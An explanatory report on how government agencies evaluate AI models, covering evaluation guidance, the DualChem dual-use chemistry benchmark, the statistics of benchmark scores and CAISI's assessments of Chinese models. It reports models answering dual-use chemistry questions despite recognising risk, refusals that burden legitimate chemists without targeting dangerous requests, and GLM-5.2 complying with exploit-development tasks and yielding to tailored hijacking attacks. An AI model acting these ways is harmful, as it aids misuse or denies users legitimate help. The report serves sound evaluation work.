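The protocol is all the procedures for running the test, from the wording of prompts to the scoring rule. The evaluators should grade every model's answers the same way. Whether they should also use the same prompts depends on the objective, because finding a model's best performance may require prompts that suit that model. Smith reports that CAISI considers whether to allow internet access a particularly important choice, since a model that can search the web may find the answers there.

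The International Network recommends starting with small runs to catch errors, numbering each version of the test, and keeping complete records of the models' answers and the judge's grades. It also describes preregistration, in which evaluators write and approve the planned experiments and a draft of the report before they receive the model. The hospital agency, for instance, could agree on the wording of its warning in advance.

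### Guidance and obligation in the EU

European developers of the most capable models face similar demands, but theirs are backed by law. Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter in the EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The steps above supply much of the evidence. Checks for contamination and grading errors support internal validity, realistic tasks and conditions support external validity, and version numbers and complete records let someone else reproduce the result.

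| | NIST AI 800-2 | International Network's guide | EU Code, Appendix 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Draft, January 2026 | July 2026 | July 2025 |
| Main readers | Technical staff who evaluate AI systems | Third-party evaluators using existing tests | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models |
| Main demand | Follow nine practices and explain the choices | Follow similar steps, with more detail on bringing out performance | Show three properties of each evaluation |
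| If someone ignores it | No penalty | No penalty | The developer must show that it meets its legal duty in another way |

The last cell needs explanation because the Code is voluntary too. The binding duty comes from Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them. Following the Code is one way to demonstrate compliance, and developers that don't sign it must use other adequate means. Skipping a step in NIST's draft may make a technical adviser's report worse, but a developer whose evaluation lacks external validity may have failed to meet a legal duty.

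Unlike guidance, an obligation therefore needs a standard of proof. NIST can tell evaluators to consider whether a test reflects real use and leave the rest to their judgement. The European Commission's AI Office has to decide how much evidence is enough, and a developer can dispute its decision. The three terms are broad enough to cover tests not yet invented, but that breadth also leaves plenty of room for dispute. Construct validity is not one of the three terms, but a regulator should still ask about it first, because a careful and reproducible test of the wrong ability provides no evidence about the risk.

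NIST's guidance is voluntary, but a US agency can make the practices in it binding on a particular vendor by writing them into a contract.

### How Scale AI and CAISSI made DualChem

The official procedure assumes that a suitable benchmark exists. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark released on 28 October 2026, shows what a government can do when it wants a new one. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how DualChem came about.

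In February 2025, the US AI Safety Institute and Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses, announced a joint research agreement. Scale had the staff and experience to build evaluations, while the government knew more about the risks and could bring the right people together. When Scale asked which area of national security to begin with, the government chose chemistry. DualChem is the first benchmark produced under the agreement.

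According to Scale, earlier benchmarks focused on openly harmful requests. DualChem instead uses realistic dual-use questions, where the same answer could serve a beneficial or harmful purpose. Experts assembled 600 questions across several areas, including molecular design, synthesis procedures and information management, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. Scale has kept the data private so that developers cannot train on it.

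Scale then tested about 30 advanced models. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Scale also compared the models' and experts' assessments of how serious each dual-use risk was, and found significant variation. Even when a model recognised that a question might be dual-use, it usually answered it.

#### Models that see a risk and still answer

A high rate of answers to dual-use questions doesn't prove that a model is unsafe, because answering is often the right thing to do. Most people who ask about a chemical process presumably have an ordinary reason, and a model that refused every such question would be useless to chemists.

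More worryingly, the researchers did not find that models refused more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, told FedScoop that she had expected this pattern. As an invented illustration, suppose a model refuses 15 of 100 high-risk, low-benefit questions and also 15 of 100 low-risk, high-benefit ones. Its refusals inconvenience legitimate users without singling out the dangerous requests. Making the model refuse more questions of every kind would not solve this problem.

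The finding's reliability depends on the ratings of risk and benefit. Experts may reasonably disagree about a question that Scale chose for its ambiguity. If two chemists often rate the same question differently, the lack of a pattern may be partly due to the ratings rather than the models. An agency should ask Scale how closely the experts agreed before criticising a developer based on the finding.

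#### What the validation establishes

The expert review is good evidence that the questions make sense and concern real chemistry. Holding back the data makes contamination less likely. The best models still miss about a third of the questions, so the test isn't yet too easy. With 600 questions marked right or wrong, chance in the selection of questions would move a score by about four percentage points either way, so the gap between 50% and 67% is too large to be luck.

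The meaning of those percentages is less clear. Fifty per cent would be well above chance on questions with four options, but no better than chance on yes-or-no questions. FedScoop doesn't report the question format, a score for human chemists, or any check of the grading. If a language model graded written answers, the warning about judges without scientific expertise applies, and CAISSI should want to see the specialists' grades for a sample.

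Sehwag said that the team also wanted to study how much a model can help a novice. The accuracy scores don't measure this, so it would take an uplift study to find out. A novice may not know which two-thirds of a model's answers are correct, but a few correct answers at the right moment could matter more than its average accuracy.

The questions will also become harder to keep secret. If Scale tested the models through the developers' online services, the questions have already passed through those companies' computers. Scale also works for private customers, so CAISSI needs to know who else can see the questions. A modest safeguard would be to hold back some questions until a result matters and have independent chemists confidentially check a random sample of the answer key.

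DualChem can support the claim that some models answer ambiguous chemistry questions better than others. If the ratings are reliable, it can also support the claim that developers have not taught their models to refuse the right questions. It can't establish that a particular model would enable a novice to do serious harm. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said that the government should analyse the results and make the policy decisions, which is sensible given these limits. He also said that Scale could repeat the process in any field the government cares about. Scale would benefit commercially from doing so, so the government should judge the first benchmark on its evidence before ordering more.

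### What civil-rights groups want from the draft

The National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other civil-society organisations welcomed the approach in NIST's draft but argued that evaluators can follow it carefully and still miss serious harm, because it has no instruction to look for discrimination.

The objection came from the National Fair Housing Alliance's experience trying out the draft on several language models that recommended homes to potential buyers. The alliance wanted to know whether the models would create or amplify racial steering, in which buyers of different races receive recommendations for different neighbourhoods. It concluded that the highest-stakes decisions came at the start, when evaluators choose what to measure. People who checked the raw data also found made-up information and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed.

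In their letter, the groups asked NIST to include disparate treatment and disparate impact in the objectives for systems in high-stakes fields. Disparate treatment means giving different answers to people who differ only in a protected characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means producing worse outcomes for a protected group, even if the system applies the same rule to everyone. The groups also asked for benchmarks in housing, lending, criminal justice, child welfare, education, healthcare and employment. They wanted systems to be monitored once in use, and advice on what to do when an evaluation finds harm.

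NIST has not published a reply, and said in January that it did not plan to publish the comments it received. Part of the answer is that a voluntary guide to automated benchmarks can't require anyone to monitor a lending system for years, however desirable that would be. An older NIST draft on AI measurement says that the institute cannot address every application individually and will develop evaluations where measurement is most needed.

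Those limits don't fully answer the criticism. The groups could reply that housing and criminal justice are exactly where the need is greatest, and that adding discrimination to the list of possible objectives would take NIST almost no effort. Tests for disparate treatment are also well suited to automation. An evaluator can send a model hundreds of pairs of requests that differ only in the buyer's apparent race and count how often the recommendations differ. The test of benefits questions described above works similarly.

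Disparate impact is harder to benchmark because it depends on who applies and what happens to them. Evaluators need data from actual use, which supports the groups' request for monitoring but also puts much of that work outside the draft's scope. It would be reasonable for NIST to include both kinds of discrimination among the objectives and state that an automated benchmark can assess only disparate treatment with much confidence.

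### Who can recommend a test, and who can remove it?

NIST's nine practices concern methods, and the Network's guide contains no list of approved tests. Different bodies give particular tests official weight in different ways. CAISSI can help create a test, as it did with DualChem, and an agency can name one in a contract. The White House can promote testing in a whole field. In August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had completed a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models.

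NIST can also run the test itself. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation programme in July to grade models on data that only the programme has. It will begin with models that work with both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. This gives one public body control over which items are used, how they are scored and when they are replaced. However, a mistake in the answer key may go unnoticed for longer because outsiders can't look for it.

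Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission supplement the benchmarks and indicators used to classify models. It does this through delegated acts, a type of secondary legislation to which the European Parliament and the member states can object. Listing a test this way takes longer than adding it to a software package, but developers know who made the decision and how to challenge it.

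The rules for removing a test are much less developed. In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons, a small standards organisation, complained that the draft treats evaluation as a one-time event, without explaining how often to repeat it or what should trigger a new test. It also noted that certification needs things an internal evaluation can do without, such as a fixed pass mark, an independent evaluator and a record of who has handled the evidence. The organisation promotes certification for AI agents, so it has an interest in the matter, but its complaint about repeat testing applies to any official use. *BetterBench* (2024) had already assessed benchmarks over their whole lifecycle and highlighted how many were close to saturation.

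An agency that recommends a test should therefore appoint someone to maintain the recommendation and set a date for reviewing it. Some events should prompt an earlier review:

- the leading models reach the top of the scale;
- the items leak or turn up in training data;
- experts find serious errors in the answer key;
- the judge model is no longer available;
- the law or the task changes.

The person who decides whether to recommend a test should not be its builder or a vendor whose product has done well on it. Both should be able to present evidence, since they may know the test better than anyone in the agency. When the agency removes a test, it should publish the date and the reason so that other agencies can reconsider decisions that relied on it. It should also say which uses it no longer recommends, because a saturated test may still be good enough for checking a cheap model. A leaked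 test may need to be removed immediately.

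## How precise is a benchmark score?

A benchmark score is an estimate of a model's ability. If evaluators ran the same test again, the model would answer some items differently. If they had written different items, the model would have found some of them easier or harder. Either change would move the score even though the model's ability had not changed. An agency needs to know how far the score might move before it treats 91% as better than 87%, or 82% as a pass.

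### Two kinds of accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two things a percentage score can mean. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the items in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar items the benchmark could have contained.

Benchmark accuracy is enough when nothing outside the test matters. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of a driving theory test whose questions are public. Agencies usually care about generalized accuracy, because claimants and attackers don't keep to a published list.

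Generalized accuracy is less certain because luck enters in two ways. The evaluators may happen to have picked items that suit the model, and the model may happen to answer well on the day. Wang separates the two using variance, a standard measure of spread:

total variance = variance between items + average variance within an item

Real models fall between two extremes, steady and erratic, and a model of either kind could score 90% on 198 items. The steady model always solves the same 178 items and fails the same 20, while the erratic model has a 90% chance of solving each item. The steady model gets the same score on every run, so evaluators know its benchmark accuracy exactly. They know its generalized accuracy much less precisely, because another 198 items might have included 12 or 28 of the kind it fails. The erratic model's score changes from run to run, and switching to new items would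 change it no more than rerunning the same ones.

### From a score to an interval

GPQA-Diamond is a selection of 198 questions from the GPQA science test. In results that NIST published for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model scored 90% on it. If it answered each question once, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the score and the generalized accuracy, is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 198) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points

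A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so it runs from about 86% to 94%. If evaluators repeated the evaluation many times with fresh items, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the generalized accuracy. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of items, so halving its width takes four times as many items.

On a 30-item test, one item is worth 3.3 points. A score of 90% has a standard error of 5.5 points, so the usual 95% interval runs from 79% to 101%, which is impossible. For a perfect score, the interval has zero width, which would mean that 30 right answers prove the model never fails. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated 80,000 small tests and found that the usual intervals were too narrow. Even with 100 items, the 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5%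 of the time. The paper recommends either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, a 1927 formula that standard software includes. The Wilson interval is 74% to 97% for 27 right out of 30, and 89% to 100% for 30 out of 30.

In the earlier example, 89 questions were too few to show whether Nava's benefits chatbot met an 80% threshold. It scored 85% with a list of answers and 76% without one. The Wilson intervals for those scores run from about 77% to 91% and from about 67% to 84%, so both include 80%.

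### When is a four-point gap a real difference?

In the same NIST results, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91% on GPQA-Diamond and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored 87%. That is about 180 and 172 correct answers, again assuming one attempt per question. The standard error of the difference between two separate scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here about 3.2 points. The 95% interval for the gap therefore runs from about −2 to +10 points. It includes zero, so these two percentages alone are not evidence that Opus 4.6 is better at such questions.

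The evaluators can do better because both models answered the same questions, so they can look only at the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The table shows two invented ways the eight-question gap could arise.

| Only the first model is right | Only the second model is right | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 questions | 2 questions | +0.7 to +7.4 points |
| 19 questions | 11 questions | −1.4 to +9.4 points |

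If the models were equally good, a split of 10 to 2 would be unusual, but a split of 19 to 11 could easily be luck. The two overall percentages are the same in both rows, so a buyer needs the results for each question to tell which row applies. Checking whether the models' separate intervals overlap is not a safe test, because they overlap in both rows even though the first row is evidence of a difference.

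When nobody has released the item-level results, a rule of thumb is that the gap between two models' scores needs to be about twice the standard error of one model's score to be distinguishable from chance. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, on many benchmarks, this standard error is about the same as the standard error of an item-by-item difference. On 198 items with scores near 90%, the threshold is a little over four points, so a four-point gap falls just short.

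### What repeated trials can and cannot reduce

Running each item several times and averaging the results reduces the error caused by the model's inconsistency. Ten attempts per item would cut the erratic model's standard error from 2.1 points to 0.7, but would not change the steady model's, because that model would give the same 198 results each time.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers an intermediate case in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across the items. Two attempts per item reduce the variance of the score by a third, and four reduce it by half. More attempts can't reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of items.

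Repeating each item helps most when evaluators also compare models item by item. Comparing this way removes much of the variation caused by item difficulty. Most of the remaining variation comes from models answering the same item differently each time, and averaging over repeats reduces it. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, Wang estimates that two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 percentage points before evaluators can tell them apart with a simple comparison. Comparing by item lowers this to 8 points, and adding repeats lowers it to between 2 and 4.

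Some evaluators mistakenly count every attempt as a new item. Treating ten attempts at each of 198 questions as 1,980 separate questions would shrink the steady model's interval to less than a third of its proper width.

Miller advises against trying to make scores more precise by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. In one of his examples, removing the randomness turns every near-even chance of a correct answer into a certain success or failure, which triples the variance between items. Wang found much the same total error at a low and a high temperature on a test of reasoning about code. The International Network notes that answers still vary at a temperature of zero, partly because of how the hosting company processes requests in batches.

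Repeats and extra items cannot correct for a grader that happens to favour one model. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that when a language model marks the answers, only adding more judges reduces this part of the error. In assessments of safety and ideology, Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that standard errors which ignored the choice of judge and prompt were 53–70% too small, so the correct ones were two to three times as large. Adding data makes this problem worse, because the confidence interval narrows around a score that another judge might not have given.

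### How many items does a test need?

Evaluators can answer this before the test with a power analysis. They choose the smallest gap they want to detect, δ, and usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real gap of that size. The number of items they need is then roughly:

n = 7.85 × V ÷ δ²

V is the variance, from item to item, of the difference between the two models' scores. Under Wang's rule, V is about 0.09 for models scoring near 90% when each model attempts each item once. Detecting a four-point gap then takes about 440 items, and a two-point gap about 1,770. A 198-item test would reliably detect only gaps of about six points or more.

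Repeating each item lowers V, which in Miller's formula is the variance between items plus each model's inconsistency divided by its number of attempts. In his example of 198 items of widely varying difficulty, making ten attempts instead of one lowers the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. He made a small arithmetic error, and the correlation he assumes between the models actually gives 12.9 and 6.8, but the conclusion is the same.

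The final score may come from only part of the test. The International Network recommends that evaluators tune their prompts on one set of items and report results on another, and suggests keeping 20–30% of the items for the final evaluation as a starting point. For a 198-item test, this leaves 40 to 59 items and roughly doubles the standard error. The Network accepts that a large benchmark can devote a smaller share to tuning. An agency with a small benchmark might tune on a different one.

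#### Items that resemble each other

All these formulas assume that the items are independent, but a model tends to pass or fail related items together. Related items include those that come from the same template, ask about the same passage, or differ by a single fact, like the benefits questions recommended earlier.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect with school maths problems from templates. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points on 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points on ten variants from each of ten templates. With ten templates, the usual 95% interval was almost as narrow as with 100, but it contained the right value only 51% of the time.

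A formula from survey research shows why. If each source supplies m items, and ρ is the correlation between items from the same source, then n items provide as much information as n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent items. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, so the 100 problems provided about as much information as 13 independent ones.

The effect can be much smaller. Programming tasks from the same software project had a typical correlation of only about 0.04. Qiu could predict the loss of precision from the public results of ten earlier systems, usually to within 3%, so an agency may be able to plan its test without paying for a pilot.

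### Ability and difficulty

An average treats every item alike, although solving a hard item says more about a strong model than solving an easy one. Psychologists have long used a model that estimates ability and difficulty together. In its simplest form:

probability of success = σ(ability − difficulty)

The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns any number x into a probability. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. If its ability is two units higher, the chance is 88%, and if it is one unit lower, the chance is 27%. This is the basic model of item response theory, and CAISI's aggregate capability scale is based on the same idea. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) uses a version that multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by a "discrimination" for each item, because some items separate strong models from weak ones more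 sharply than others.

The same equation is simpler in terms of odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The logarithm of the odds equals ability minus difficulty. Because this is a plain sum, evaluators can add a term for any other factor that might matter, such as the scaffold or the language of the question. Statisticians call the result a generalized linear model.

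NIST's proposal, the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), also treats the items as a sample. A basic version assumes that item difficulties follow a bell curve and estimates the curve's width. The GLMM is called "mixed" because it combines fixed quantities, such as each tested model's ability, with random ones, such as the difficulty of whichever items the evaluators happened to use.

The GLMM can then estimate generalized accuracy by averaging the chance of success over the whole curve, including difficulties that no test item had. For a model with an ability of 2, the average is 88% if every item has a difficulty of zero. If the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, it falls to about 78%, because hard items lower the average more than easy items raise it.

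### What NIST found with 22 models

Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, the reasoning test BIG-Bench Hard, and Global-MMLU Lite, which tests knowledge in several languages. They compared it with a simple average and an average over several attempts per item.

The methods gave similar scores for generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, but their intervals differed. NIST's *New Report* explains that the simple average had the widest intervals, repeated attempts narrowed them, and the GLMM narrowed them further. For benchmark accuracy, the simple average's intervals were too wide because it counted differences between the items as error even though the items were fixed. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly on the benchmark itself without good evidence that they differ on similar questions.

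The GLMM also estimated how hard each question was. Chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question-writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide, since questions labelled "hard undergraduate" were typically about as difficult for the models as those labelled "expert". NIST suggests that people and language models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. Either way, an agency shouldn't assume that a model which passes the "expert" questions will also pass those labelled easier.

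Models can get the same average score on two tasks but differ in how consistently they answer each question. In BIG-Bench Hard, models scored roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. They tended to get each penguin question consistently right or consistently wrong, and their scores varied more between questions than on Formal Fallacies, where repeated answers to the same question were less consistent. Adding questions would therefore do most to improve the penguin estimate, while repeated attempts at each question would help the Formal Fallacies estimate more. Consistent failures are also easier to plan around, because staff can learn which questions not to give the model.

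### If the assumptions fail

The GLMM gets its extra precision from extra assumptions, so its narrower intervals are only trustworthy if those assumptions are roughly right.

The hardest assumption to defend is that the items resemble a random sample from some wider population. The review described earlier found that few benchmark authors sample at random. If the authors chose items because they were easy to collect, the statistical model still produces a generalized accuracy, but nobody can say exactly which questions it covers. Simpler methods have the same problem when used to generalize.

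The basic GLMM also assumes that the same items are hard for all models. A model that is strong in chemistry and weak in physics breaks this assumption, and its interval may be too narrow as a result. Wrong answers in the key violate the bell-curve assumption by adding a cluster of items on which good models are always marked wrong. Intervals will also be too narrow if some items are related and the GLMM doesn't account for this. Evaluators can add terms for subject or source, but only if they suspect the problem.

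The reliability of difficulty estimates also depends on how much data they are based on. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* used results from 1,000 models, and two separate groups of 500 gave almost identical difficulties, but NIST had results from only 22 models. Wang is more sceptical of the approach, citing earlier work in which item response theory did not work well for language models, and argues that inconsistent answers make it hard to learn anything reliable about a single question. NIST's estimates are probably sound enough to compare the difficulty of chemistry and physics questions, but not to justify deleting a question based on its estimate alone.

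UK AISI has developed similar methods. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue that these methods are especially useful with fewer than 20 results per evaluation, because each estimate can borrow information from related ones. They also warn that someone has to check whether the calculation has settled on a stable answer and whether the model fits the data. NIST sees the ability to check some assumptions as an advantage of the GLMM. An agency without a statistician can start by comparing the GLMM's score with the plain average. NIST found the two close when the model was well specified, so a large gap suggests that something is wrong. With only two vendors and several hundred items, the item-by-item comparison is usually enough.

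### What a purchaser should ask for

NIST's draft guide to benchmark evaluations recommends confidence intervals or standard errors, as Smith reports. A purchaser can put more specific demands in the contract:

- the number of items, how many separate sources they came from, and the number of attempts at each;
- a 95% interval for every score that matters to the decision, with the method and the kind of accuracy it refers to;
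- the item-by-item difference between competing products, with its own interval;
- the smallest difference that the test could reliably detect, calculated beforehand;
- whether the interval allows for the choice of judge and prompt;
- the result of every attempt at every item, with full logs, so that someone else can repeat the analysis.

The purchaser should also check what the error bars on a chart represent. In CAISI's assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, one chart shows 95% intervals and another shows standard errors. For the same uncertainty, standard-error bars are about half as long as 95% interval bars.

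A contract with a pass mark should state which end of the interval has to clear it. Luettgau and colleagues point out that it would be odd to treat a model as harmless at 24.9% and risky at 25.1%. An agency buying a tool can require the lower end to be above the pass mark, so that a test with too few items makes it harder for the vendor to pass. A score of 90% on 198 items would then meet a pass mark of 80%, but the same score on 30 items would not. For a dangerous ability, the upper end should be below the limit.

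## How do government evaluators reach an overall verdict on a model?

Officials usually want one answer when they ask how good a rival country's new model is, but evaluators have a table of scores that support different conclusions. Evaluators must make a series of choices to turn those scores into a verdict, and some of those choices affect the answer more than chance does. CAISI's assessments of Chinese models show this well, because the centre has published several since 2025 and changed its method along the way.

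In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and it solved over 20% more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. When one model wins on nearly every benchmark, counting wins is good enough for an overall verdict.

CAISI's verdict was less satisfactory that November, when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. The centre called the model "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek's V3.1, particularly in cybersecurity and mathematics. On two cybersecurity benchmarks, the new model scored 50.5% to V3.1's 36.7% on CVE-Bench, and both scored 40% on Cybench. Whether that is a modest improvement depends on how much each benchmark counts, and the centre had no published rule for combining them.

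By May 2026, CAISI (2026) had placed DeepSeek V4 Pro on a single scale of capability and concluded that it was about eight months behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the time. DeepSeek had published the model's weights, making it an "open-weight" model, so CAISI could run it on rented computers.

### The tests behind "eight months"

The table gives the scores of DeepSeek V4 Pro and two American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

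| Domain | Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32%* |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| | PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | Answer olympiad and research-level questions | 79% | 72% | 74% |
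| | GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Work out the rule behind a puzzle | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve competition problems | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| | PUMaC 2024 | Solve competition problems | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| | SMT 2025 | Solve competition problems | 99% | 94% | 96% |
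| All five | Single scale | | 1,260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

*CAISI estimated this score from part of the benchmark.

CAISI committed to the suite before it saw the results. This practice, called pre-commitment, stops evaluators from running 20 benchmarks and reporting only the nine that suit them. Comparing CAISI's results with DeepSeek's own technical report suggests how much selection can matter. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, but on CAISI's suite it looked like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. This does not mean DeepSeek was dishonest, because developers tend to report the tests they had in mind during training.

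The weighting also affects the result. The five domains count equally, as do the benchmarks within each domain, so the table's one abstract reasoning test carries as much weight as its three mathematics tests together. A plain average of the nine scores puts DeepSeek V4 Pro about five points behind Opus 4.6. Averaging within each domain first, and then across domains, puts it almost eight points behind. The centre's weighting is easy to defend, because three similar mathematics tests, on which all three models score above 90%, would otherwise make up a third of the verdict. But another equally reasonable set of domains would have given a different gap.

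### Keeping the conditions equal

A comparison is fair only if no model gets more help than another. For tasks that need an agent, CAISI gave every model the same simple scaffold, the ReAct agent in the Inspect software, and limited how many tokens (the word fragments that language models process) a model could read and write per task.

The limit was a million "weighted" tokens for PortBench and the hacking puzzles, and half a million for SWE-bench Verified. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which used the same limits, gives the formula:

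weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose an agent writes 300,000 tokens, reads a million tokens of new material, and rereads its own growing record at every step, bringing its total input to 20 million tokens. It has used 300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000 = 930,000 weighted tokens and is almost out of budget. The small weight on total input keeps an agent from exhausting its budget just by rereading.

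Equal budgets and scaffolds make models easier to compare, but they may not show each model at its best. A developer may have trained its model to work with a more elaborate scaffold, and a cheap model might do better if every model had the same number of dollars instead of the same number of tokens. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of its prompts, scaffold and budgets. This does little harm to the comparison if every model's score falls by about the same amount, but the published scores don't show whether that happens.

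CAISI also checked that it had set up the model correctly, because a wrong server setting can make a model look weaker than it is. It used the settings DeepSeek recommended and then reproduced the company's own result on GPQA-Diamond. A faulty installation would probably have lowered that score. The check is less informative about the model's performance as an agent, because a multiple-choice question doesn't test whether it can use tools properly over hundreds of steps.

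### What the points mean

To get from the table to the single scale, CAISI fitted the basic ability-and-difficulty model from the last section to the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks.

The fit needs more benchmarks than the nine in the table because the scale has to include older models. A model from early 2025 may never have been run on PortBench, and no one runs the newest models on tests that are now too easy. If some models in between were run on both kinds of test, their results show how much harder the new tasks are than the old ones, and the fit can place all the models on one scale. The GLM-5.2 assessment used six older benchmarks alongside nine current ones to make this link.

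The units come from the Elo system for rating chess players. A gap of 400 points is a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task:

ratio of odds = 10^(gap ÷ 400)

GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the ratio of their odds of success is 10^1.15, or about 14 to 1. The practical effect depends on how hard the task is. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, which is a success rate of about 93%. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves it 90% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99% of the time, and many users would never notice the difference.

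Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful, so a score of 800 isn't a pass or a percentage. The ± figures are 95% intervals. If the errors on the two scores are independent, the gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro is 460 ± 40 points, so the ratio of odds is between 11 and 18. By the same calculation, the interval for DeepSeek V4 Pro's 51-point lead over OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini, which scored 749 ± 46, barely includes zero.

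### From points to months

Few officials think in odds, so CAISI also expressed the gap as a time lag. Its chart plots each model's score against its release date, with one trend line for American models and another for Chinese ones. The horizontal distance shows how long before DeepSeek V4 Pro American models reached the same level. The nearest match was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. The two trend lines were also roughly eight months apart, so the figure doesn't depend on a single pair of models.

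The trend lines also depend on evaluators' choices. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI fitted straight lines to frontier models only, and counted a model as frontier if it scored higher than every earlier model from the same country. The lines start with OpenAI's o1, when frontier models began to reason at length before answering. A different starting point could change the slopes and therefore the distance between the lines. The shaded band around each line shows the range of straight lines that would plausibly fit, so it doesn't account for the possibility that progress isn't linear.

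Chance contributes little to the uncertainty in the lag. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the American frontier rose by some 460 points in roughly eight months, or nearly 60 points a month. An error of 28 points would then change the estimated lag by about two weeks, while switching between DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks and CAISI's changes it by six months.

A lag in months describes when American models passed a certain level, but it is easy to misread as a forecast of when Chinese models will reach today's American level. That could take much more or less than eight months, depending on how fast each side improves.

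The lag in months can stay the same even as the gap in ability grows. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen benchmarks in a similar way and estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cybersecurity. When such a model appears, a Chinese model that matched last autumn's best American model still matches it, so its lag in months is unchanged, but it is now much further behind in points. A security official worried about the strongest model's abilities should ask for the gap in points as well as in months.

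### GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on 8 July 2026. This time it named American models that performed similarly instead of stating how many months GLM-5.2 lagged behind. GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025 overall, and to Opus 4.6 from February 2026 in cybersecurity. Since Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, it was about six months behind overall and four months behind in cybersecurity. Naming a comparable model is the better practice because readers may have used GPT-5.2 and can judge for themselves what it can do.

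For each subject, CAISI set out its overall judgement, its own results and any claims by the developer. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but in its tests the model scored 41.7% on PortBench, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 real flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, with credit for each stage reached. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on it, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview.

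CAISI kept safeguards and security out of the capability scale and described those results as "mixed". GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten exploit-development tasks, even over as many as 300 messages. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it, but attacks that the centre's automated system tailored to each model succeeded sooner on GLM-5.2 than on the American models. Averaging these results would hide differences that a security team needs to know about.

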